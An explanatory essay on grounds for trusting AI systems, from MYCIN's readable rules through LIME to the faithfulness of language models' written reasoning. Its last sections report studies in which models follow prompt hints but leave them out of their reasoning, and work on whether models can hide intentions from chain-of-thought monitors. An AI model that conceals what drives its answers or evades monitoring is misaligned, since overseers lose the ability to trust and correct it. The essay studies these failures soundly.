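# Grounds for trusting AI systems, from readable rules to tests of dangerous ability

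## What does it mean to have grounds for trusting an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, score loan applications and write software. The people who act on their output usually cannot check it case by case, so they need a general reason to expect it to be good enough. Such a reason is a ground for trust. Over about fifty years, engineers, regulators and users have relied on five main grounds: people could read the system's rules, the system gave reasons for its answers, it scored well on standard tests, attackers tried to break it and failed, or tests found it unable to do serious harm. Each ground uses evidence about a system to support a claim about how it will behave later, when other people use it. That inference rests on assumptions about the system, and whether they hold depends largely on what kind of system it is.

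### Written rules and trained networks

A person writes every instruction in an ordinary computer program. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which advised on matters such as medical treatment, worked this way too. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, which anyone with enough patience could read.

A neural network is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that reads X-rays, for example, takes in each image as a grid of brightness values. It multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple function to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces a number, such as 0.93 for "pneumonia". The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. To train the network, developers repeatedly show it examples with known answers, measure the error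 in each output, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Deep learning is this method with many layers. By 2019, Massachusetts General Hospital was running all of its 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through a deep learning model, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019).

A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the preceding text. It writes by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate well, which teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems.

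Nobody writes the rules of either kind of model. Developers choose the data, the size and shape of the network and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and an engineer can print out every one and still be unable to say what the model will do with a new input. Developers accept this because they do not know how to write the rules themselves; no radiologist, for example, can state in code what a tumour looks like in every scan. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who observed that deep learning gives the right results most of the time, but that when it does not, its users cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a changed environment.

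### From evidence to claim

In 1958 the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a scheme for breaking everyday arguments into parts. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) works through his standard example, the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. If a challenger asks for evidence, the person making the claim answers that Harry was born in Bermuda, which is the datum. If the challenger then asks how the datum supports the claim, the answer has to be a general statement, which Toulmin calls the warrant, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The backing for the warrant is the nationality law of the time. Since "generally" leaves room for exceptions, the claim takes a qualifier, "presumably", and certain conditions of rebuttal would defeat it, such as Harry's parents having been aliens or Harry having become an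 American.

Now take an argument that turns up in some form in a great many product announcements: the model scored 95%, so users can rely on it. Suppose the model reads chest X-rays and got 950 of 1,000 test scans right. The score is the evidence and the reliability is the claim. The warrant goes unstated, and once written out it is longer than the argument:

A model that answers 95% of a test set correctly will generally get about the same share of its users' cases right, and those users can accept one wrong answer in twenty.

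Statistics can support the first half of the claim, provided the test scans resemble those the hospital will see, but the second half is a medical judgement that statistics cannot settle. There are several possible rebuttals. The test scans may come from another hospital with different machines, or some of them may have been in the training data. The fifty errors may all be urgent cases. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, which is hardly a concern for an X-ray reader but is one for recent language models.

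Toulmin distinguished evidence for a claim from the removal of a rebuttal. Learning that Harry's parents were not aliens rules out one way the presumption that he is British could fail, but does not itself show that he is British. Similarly, an audit that finds no test scans in the training data protects the inference from the score to the claim without changing the score.

He also held that fields differ in the backing they accept. Taxonomy backs the statement that a whale is a mammal, a statute backs the one about Bermudans, and population statistics back the one about a Saudi Arabian's religion. These standards change over time, and people can improve on them. Some critics saw this as relativism, because if every field sets its own standards, nobody outside can object to them. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume on the scheme, count four separate attempts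 in that volume to defend Toulmin against this charge. The worry becomes practical when the people who build a system also decide what counts as a good test of it.

Psychologists who design intelligence tests and school examinations have a related theory, validity theory, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry it over to machine learning in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

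Here F is a set of models, M(F) their measured scores, A some further assumptions and I the inference someone wants to draw. The inference follows from the scores and the assumptions together, but not from the scores alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka take this account from the testing theorist Michael Kane. It treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so a test is valid only for a stated inference. A rival account treats validity as a property of the instrument itself, for instance a causal link between the thing measured and the reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as compatible. In their procedure, the tester states the inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against those conditions, narrows the inference to what the evidence supports, and then repeats the process.

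Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With proper sampling, a model's score on ImageNet supports a conclusion about new photographs from the same source. Concluding that the model will do well on other collections takes more assumptions, and concluding that it is good at classifying images in general takes still more. Toulmin would add "presumably" to such conclusions to show that they do not strictly follow from the evidence. In the formula, the conclusion does strictly follow, and all the doubt is about the assumptions, A. This is useful because a person who distrusts the conclusion has to say which assumption they think is false.

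The gap between M and I is especially large in tests for danger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on safety evaluations that nobody measures biological risk by carrying out an attack. Evaluators instead measure stand-ins, such as whether a model gives accurate laboratory information or whether people plan faster with its help. Any conclusion about real attacks requires an assumption linking the stand-in to the harm.

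### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor. People who rely on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but they aren't betrayed. Annette Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, and that this is because trusting someone means counting on their goodwill. Others object that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and philosophers don't agree on what the extra factor is. If it is a motive such as goodwill, people can rely on an AI system but perhaps not trust it.

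Trustworthiness is a property of the party being relied on, while trust is an attitude of the person relying on it, and either can exist without the other. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate both from trusting behaviour. A clerk who doesn't trust a system at all may still follow its advice because the employer insists on it.

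*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust without reference to goodwill. A person trusts a model when they believe it will meet a particular contract and accept that they could lose something if it does not. A contract is any stated expectation, such as correct diagnoses or equal treatment of people of different races. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can meet it.

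They call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. (Toulmin used "warrant" differently, to mean a rule of inference.) To test whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, something other than the model's quality was producing it, perhaps a polished interface. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

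Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways that warranted trust can arise, using doctors as an example. One doctor earns trust by citing respectable studies for a diagnosis, and another by having a long record of correct diagnoses. The first kind, intrinsic trust, is based on the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model really reaches its answers, and that process must match the user's own idea of sound reasoning. A layperson may therefore be unable to gain intrinsic trust in a model for an expert task, however simple the model is. The second kind, extrinsic trust, is based on the model's behaviour and amounts to trust in the evaluation scheme. It requires that the test data represent the cases to come, that the world not change much in the meantime, and that the evaluation measure what the system is trusted to do.

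Their treatment of accuracy complicates the 95% example. A model might be right only half the time overall on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin flip, but right far more often for one group of applicants than for another. An explanation that reveals this pattern, which a single accuracy score hides, makes the model useful because its user then knows when to believe it.

Some researchers prefer to avoid the word "trust". *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) calls it a contested construct and instead discusses "appropriate reliance", which occurs when people follow the system where they were wrong and it was right, and keep their own correct answer where it was wrong. Appropriate reliance is easier to count than trust, but only once the right answers are known. Engineers and regulators can usually use the thin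 sense of trust, which is relying on a system for a stated purpose with something to lose.

### Whether justification requires a look inside

The two doctors illustrate a dispute in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. One side holds that a person is justified in believing a system's output only if someone can show how the system arrived at it. This position is usually called transparency. London reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that people in medicine sometimes say trust requires more than accuracy, because the system, or the expert using it, must also be able to justify a recommendation from the causes and principles of the field. Modern tools try to supply something similar for trained models. For a diagnosis of flu, the explanation tool LIME can indicate that sneezing and headache counted in favour and the absence of fatigue counted against.

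Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that this demand is excessive. They start from Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity, in which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter for justifying its result. The person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to check them all in the time a human being has. The second problem is unavoidable for most scientific computing, so if justification required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing their own simulations. Neural networks add a further difficulty, because someone who followed every multiplication would still not know what the weights stand for.

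Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which holds that a belief in a computer's result is justified if the process that produced it tends to give true results. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine, whose good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability, all external to the program's run: checks of the code against the mathematics and of the results against the world, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends their view from simulations to machine learning and adds social evidence, such as replication and open debate.

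Durán's main example against transparency is a face classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. It reached 0.954 on a ranking measure, meaning it would score a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95 times in 100. Durán reads the figure as 95% of faces correctly classified, which is a different quantity. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, and they took this as a sign that the original network had found a real pattern.

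None of that justifies the belief that a given person is a criminal. Law and social circumstance define crime, and no accepted theory connects it with the curve of a mouth. Durán argues that tracing the output back to facial measurements does not help, because this justifies the result by the same functions that produced it. Computational reliabilism gives grounds for rejecting the classifier, which has no basis in established science. But Durán concedes in a footnote that defenders of explanation tools have a reply, which is that a list of the traits the network used would let an expert see that they have nothing to do with crime. The expert's grounds for rejecting the system would then come from examining how it works.

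Reliabilism also has problems. The methods used to show that a system is reliable must themselves be shown to be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. Humphreys, who had earlier urged giving up on transparency, later objected that reliability depends on more than how often a system is right. If a face-matching program with an excellent record wrongly places one innocent person at a crime scene, that error may be grave enough to withdraw the label "reliable", though it barely changes the program's average accuracy. Durán answers that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he sets out conditions for suspending or revising the judgement that a system is reliable. His answer gives users a way to respond to a grave error, but the first such error may still surprise them.

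Reliability also varies with the group used to measure it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system. The doctor can't follow the advice to defer to whichever is more reliable until someone decides whether to compare them on the whole population, the local community or patients with one disease. Durán grants that a system may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment. It was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

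Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, challenges the claim that outside evidence is enough, and argues that a device's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that people subject to an automated decision lack the statistical training to assess a model's reliability, so developers and authorities have to do it. A person refused a loan, for example, has to rely on their assessment.

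### Five grounds and their assumptions

People who want to see an AI system's reasoning can use readable rules and explanations, while those who want a record of its behaviour can use test scores, failed attacks and tests of dangerous ability. The dates below are approximate and mark when each ground was most influential.

| Ground | Period | Typical system | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules (inspectability) | 1970s and 1980s | An expert system such as MYCIN, which advised on treating infections | Whoever reads the rules can foresee what they will do together |
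| Explanations | Mid-2010s onward; since about 2022 also the reasoning that language models write out | An image classifier or credit scorer with an explanation tool | The explanation is faithful: it reflects the computation that produced the answer |
| Benchmark scores, from fixed tasks with a scoring rule | Late 1980s onward, strongest in the 2010s | An image classifier tested on ImageNet | The test cases resemble real use, and the score measures what users need |
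| Adversarial search, a deliberate hunt for failures | From about 2014 for image classifiers, 2022 for chatbots | A chatbot that testers try to talk into harmful answers | The testers searched at least as well as real attackers will |
| Inability to do harm | From about 2023 | A large language model before release | The testers drew out the most the model can do |

Each period added a ground for trust without replacing the earlier ones, and the periods are not in strict chronological order. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the American defence research agency DARPA adopted shared tasks with unseen test data in the late 1980s, well before anyone built explanation tools for deep networks. Expert systems could already justify their advice by listing the rules they had used. Hospitals and banks still run systems on hand-written rules. When a developer releases a language model today, its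 system card, the document that reports the model's tests, often includes benchmark scores, the results of attacks by hired testers and tests of dangerous abilities, each of which provides a different ground for trust.

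## Why did readable rules count as a reason to trust expert systems?

During the 1970s, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating serious infections. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic for a very sick patient before the laboratory has identified the organism, and the Stanford group had found considerable evidence that physicians often chose badly. The group also assumed that physicians would not take advice from a program they could not question, and therefore wanted doctors to be able to see MYCIN's medical knowledge and follow how the program used it.

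### How MYCIN reached and explained its advice

MYCIN had two main parts. The knowledge base held the medical rules, and a separate program, the interpreter, applied them to a patient. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the builders' own book on the project, recounts that the two doctors who supplied the early rules found them easier to understand and criticise than the alternative, a network of linked facts. Here is one rule, Rule 037, slightly simplified:

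IF the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a certain dye), and
it is rod-shaped, and
it can grow with or without oxygen, and
the patient did not catch it in hospital,
THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor. To set it, the builders asked a specialist how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew that the conditions were true. Roughly, the number is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

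CF ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence, and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence. If the evidence raises a doctor's estimate from 20% to 84%, it removes 64 of the 80 points of doubt, which gives a factor of 0.8. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's last chapter, the builders concede that the numbers were never pure probabilities, since they also reflected how dangerous it would be to miss a disease, and that the group's attempt to justify them from probability theory was flawed. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter, reports that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed when two members of the group varied the numbers over a wide range.

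The interpreter used backward chaining, starting from a goal and searching for rules that could achieve it. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism. Rule 003 can do that, but only if the organism's family is known, so finding the family becomes a new goal. Rule 037 can establish the family, but it depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule can establish that, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for the answer.

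*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a consultation in which the doctor types WHY instead of answering MYCIN's fifteenth question. MYCIN displays Rule 037 in English, listing the first three conditions as already established and the fourth as open. The doctor types WHY again and gets the rule one level up, Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor then asks HOW the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for an organism that grows only without oxygen. When the doctor types a last HOW, about the gram stain, MYCIN shows that the doctor supplied this fact in answer to question 11. The doctor can use WHY to move up the chain of goals and HOW to move down it, until they reach either a rule or a fact they entered.

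The feature began as a debugging aid that printed the current rule in LISP, the project's programming language. The builders later gave a broader reason for it in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Users who see how a system reaches its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust it on new cases, they argued. They added that doctors must understand the advice because they are morally and legally responsible for acting on it. In Toulmin's terms, the datum is a line of reasoning that a doctor has read and approved, and the warrant is that a program which reasons soundly on the cases a doctor has checked will generally do so on the next one. The builders predicted that users would trust such a system, but whether users would be right to do so depends on the warrant.

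### A blinded test and a survey

MYCIN's builders also tested its advice. In two early studies, experts approved of about 75% of it, but they knew they were judging a computer, and one complained that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) therefore hid the source of each recommendation. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. For each case the study collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient actually received, and those of five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, giving 800 ratings. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator thought it equivalent to their own choice or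 a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the student failed in three cases. But MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The reported significance test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

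Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation, and say that the program still needed study in a clinic, where its effect on patients was unknown. MYCIN's builders never tested it on hospital wards. The evaluators' ratings were also an uncertain standard. *The Problem of Evaluation* later found that two evaluators chosen at random would disagree about a prescription roughly four times in ten, and that 37 of the 800 ratings were inconsistent with the same evaluator's other answers. The builders had originally wanted 90% approval before any clinical use, but concluded that even human experts could not reach that figure.

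The evaluators in this study saw only prescriptions, so an opaque program could have earned the same score as one with readable rules. The result therefore supports what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. Yet doctors also wanted explanations. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the Stanford group's survey of 146 physicians, who rated fifteen possible requirements for such a program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45 and never making an error in treatment scored −0.25.

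The two low-scoring items called for perfection, which human colleagues don't offer either, so these figures don't show that doctors cared little about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a system as good as a human expert if it could also explain itself, and would reject one that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The sample was not typical of American doctors, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing and the rest were Stanford faculty and affiliates, a group in which 41% returned the form. The survey also recorded what doctors said they would want, which may differ from what they would use.

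### The asthma rule

A project in the 1990s gave a better reason for wanting to read the rules than doctors' preferences. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model on patient records instead of writing rules by hand, and a neural network did best. On one dataset it scored 0.86 on the ranking measure used for Wu and Zhang's face classifier, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds them up.

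Another method produced readable rules but was less accurate than the network. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals treated asthmatics with pneumonia as emergencies, often sending them straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

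The test score could not reveal this danger because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning such patterns raises a model's score. The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew how to correct it, but could not tell what else the network had learned that might need correcting. They therefore chose logistic regression for patients and gave up some accuracy.

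Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and used a model that is both readable and accurate:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. A doctor can look at all 56 graphs. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a widely used opaque method. It had learned the asthma pattern, but an expert could remove the pattern by setting asthma's contribution to zero.

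*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the graphs also showed lower risk for patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain. The readable rules of the 1990s had contained neither pattern. The team had found one danger in the data by reading those rules but had missed at least two more. Caruana adds that the patterns are not wrong in themselves. An insurer forecasting its costs would want them in the model, because asthmatics who get the usual care really do die less often. Someone reading the rule therefore has to know from another source what the model is for.

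### What a reader of the rules has to assume

Readable rules are a reason to trust a system only if they are the rules that produce its output, a reader can work out what they do together, and they are correct for the system's purpose. MYCIN's builders found problems on all three points.

MYCIN translated its English explanations from the same rules that the interpreter applied, so the text matched the program unusually closely. But the explanations did not show the interpreter, which was ordinary code. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes how this omission became a problem when Clancey tried to use MYCIN to teach medical students. The interpreter tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so MYCIN often asked one question before another only because the rule behind it had a lower number.

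The order of conditions within a rule also had hidden effects. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. Logically, their order makes no difference, but the interpreter checked age first, which stopped MYCIN from asking whether a small child drank. The rule's writer had put the age condition first for that purpose, but the rule's text didn't show this.

The rules became harder to understand together as their number grew. Each rule might make sense alone, but when many applied at once, their small contributions could push the certainty of every hypothesis towards 0.99, and the program could no longer distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Terms also drifted in meaning, and "significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. When Clancey reorganised the rules for a successor program, he needed many hours with the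 people who wrote them to unravel them. New rules could also worsen MYCIN's advice on cases it had handled well. The remedy in *The Problem of Evaluation* was to keep a library of old cases and rerun them after every change, so the builders were by then relying on tests to find out what their readable rules did.

It is hard to tell from reading a rule whether it is correct, because the rule usually omits its reason. Clancey's example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, but MYCIN did not contain the reason. Physicians often could not supply reasons either, and were slow and tentative when asked to justify rules they believed and followed. Clancey later remarked that a more accurate label for the list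 of rules would have been "our representations" of what the doctors know.

Missing rules are even harder to spot. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. This could have happened even if every rule in the knowledge base was correct.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

By the 2010s, companies and public bodies were using opaque models in medicine and criminal justice, and researchers were developing tools to explain the models' outputs after the fact. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes afterward. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. *Interpretable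 Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, restates her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists.

The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate, and the pneumonia team of the 1990s did give up accuracy for readability. Rudin and her allies reply that this trade-off often doesn't exist. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), also co-written by Rudin, doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and complains that most people never try to build a readable model. The later pneumonia results support her on records of that kind. The burden of proof she would impose is very heavy, though, since no hospital can examine every readable model that someone might build. The survey itself predicts that the rule would nearly end the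 use of black boxes for such decisions.

Another objection is that people can read a model and still miss its errors. The survey mentions experiments on how people use readable models, some with "nonintuitive results". In one set, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

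Durán and Formanek's reliabilism suggests a different reply, that a good record justifies belief whether or not anyone can read the model. The pneumonia network is a difficult case for this view because its record was excellent. A reliabilist can correctly answer that a record on patients who received the usual care is little evidence about a policy that would change that care, but the team realised this only because someone had read a rule about asthma.

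Rudin's proposal also depends on whether a readable model exists. The pneumonia model is readable partly because each of its 46 inputs, such as age or heart rate, already means something to a doctor. A single pixel in a photograph has no such meaning, although Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace opaque ones. The difficulty is greater for language models. Nobody has built a readable model that writes and reasons nearly as well as they do, so a developer would have a strong case for the exemption in Rudin's rule.

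## When is a model's explanation a reason to trust it?

MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it ran, which a doctor could read. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, so explanations of it come from a separate tool or from text the model writes, and either may differ from the calculation that produced the answer. Anyone who trusts a model because of its explanation is assuming that the explanation matches the calculation closely enough for the purpose at hand.

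### Explaining one answer at a time

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, the tool behind the flu example, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME ignores the model's weights. It only feeds the model inputs and records the outputs, so it works on almost any classifier. One of their examples is a program that sorts messages from online discussion groups into atheist and Christian ones. To explain why the program labelled a message "atheist", LIME takes these steps:

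1. It makes many altered copies of the message, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheist".
3. It gives more importance to the copies that differ least from the original.
4. It fits a simple formula, which adds up one number for each word present, to the recorded probabilities.
5. It reports the few words with the largest numbers.

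In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, πₓ measures closeness to the original message x, L is the mismatch between f and g on the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. If the word "Posting" gets a weight of 0.15, deleting it should lower the probability of "atheist" by about 15 percentage points.

The classifier was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted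 it.

In both cases the explanation gave people a reason to distrust the model. A sensible-looking explanation is weaker evidence for trusting it, because the formula holds only near the input it was fitted to. The classifier may rely on different words in the next message.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning behind a model's output. Researchers had often confused the two. The paper describes a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

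People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because they would need to know already how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve users' decisions doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because the odd highlights would make them suspicious of the wrong answers, even though every highlight would misstate what the model had used.

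Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the model or the input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 for saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most affect a network's output. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. Some kinds of map changed a great deal, as they should have, but others, including the popular Guided Backpropagation, barely changed when the weights did. These maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without identifying them. Later work showed that a developer can design a biased classifier so that explanation tools make it look harmless.

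Jacovi and Goldberg expected such refutations to continue. An explanation simplifies the model, so it has to be wrong about some inputs, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of perfect faithfulness. Every method fails that standard, so it doesn't help users choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for measuring the degree of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A tool might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. They left how to measure this as an open problem.

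They would hold Rudin's alternative, readable models, to the same standard. Some researchers had treated a language model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word, as a built-in explanation. Others then trained models that made the same predictions with different attention weights.

### The reasoning that language models write

Since about 2022, language models have produced their own explanations by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Unlike a LIME report, this text can affect the answer. But models learn from human text, which is full of reasonable-sounding justifications, so a model may write one for an answer it would have given anyway.

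In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. They added features to the prompt that should have made no difference. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was option (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models justified their wrong answers with arguments about the problem itself. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the added feature.

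In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message implying that someone had obtained the answer without permission. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

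In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared their chains of thought with their final answers. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5% of cases, and in 11.8% the words appeared in neither. These figures look much better for chains of thought than Anthropic's, but they measure something weaker, because Young searched for keywords. Some of these, such as "pattern" and "source", are common enough to turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. In a companion study, Young found that changing how the text is classified can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

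A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it acted on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) counted an admission only when the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in identical words returned by a tool. When their answers followed the preference, all 15 models stated this decision less often if the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. AI agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put hints in the user's message probably overstate how faithful the agents' reasoning is.

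### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

A model can follow a hint without any written reasoning, so it may not have needed the chain of thought in these experiments. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind defended chains of thought on this basis in 2025. They distinguished rationalisation, in which the text justifies an answer the model already has, from computation, in which the model needs the text to reach the answer. A person can pick option (A) on a friend's advice without writing anything down, but most people need paper to multiply two long numbers, and someone else can then read their working.

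Emmons and colleagues expected some kinds of severe harm to require many steps of reasoning, which a model would have to write out. To test this, they made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to calculate the hinted answer. The models then showed the calculation in their chains of thought. They could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor (the person or program reading the text).

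On this view, catching a harmful plan requires the text to contain enough for a monitor to detect the plan, a property called monitorability. The text does not have to be a faithful record of everything that influenced the model. Checking a hiring tool for bias still requires faithfulness, because the bias may influence the result without any written reasoning.

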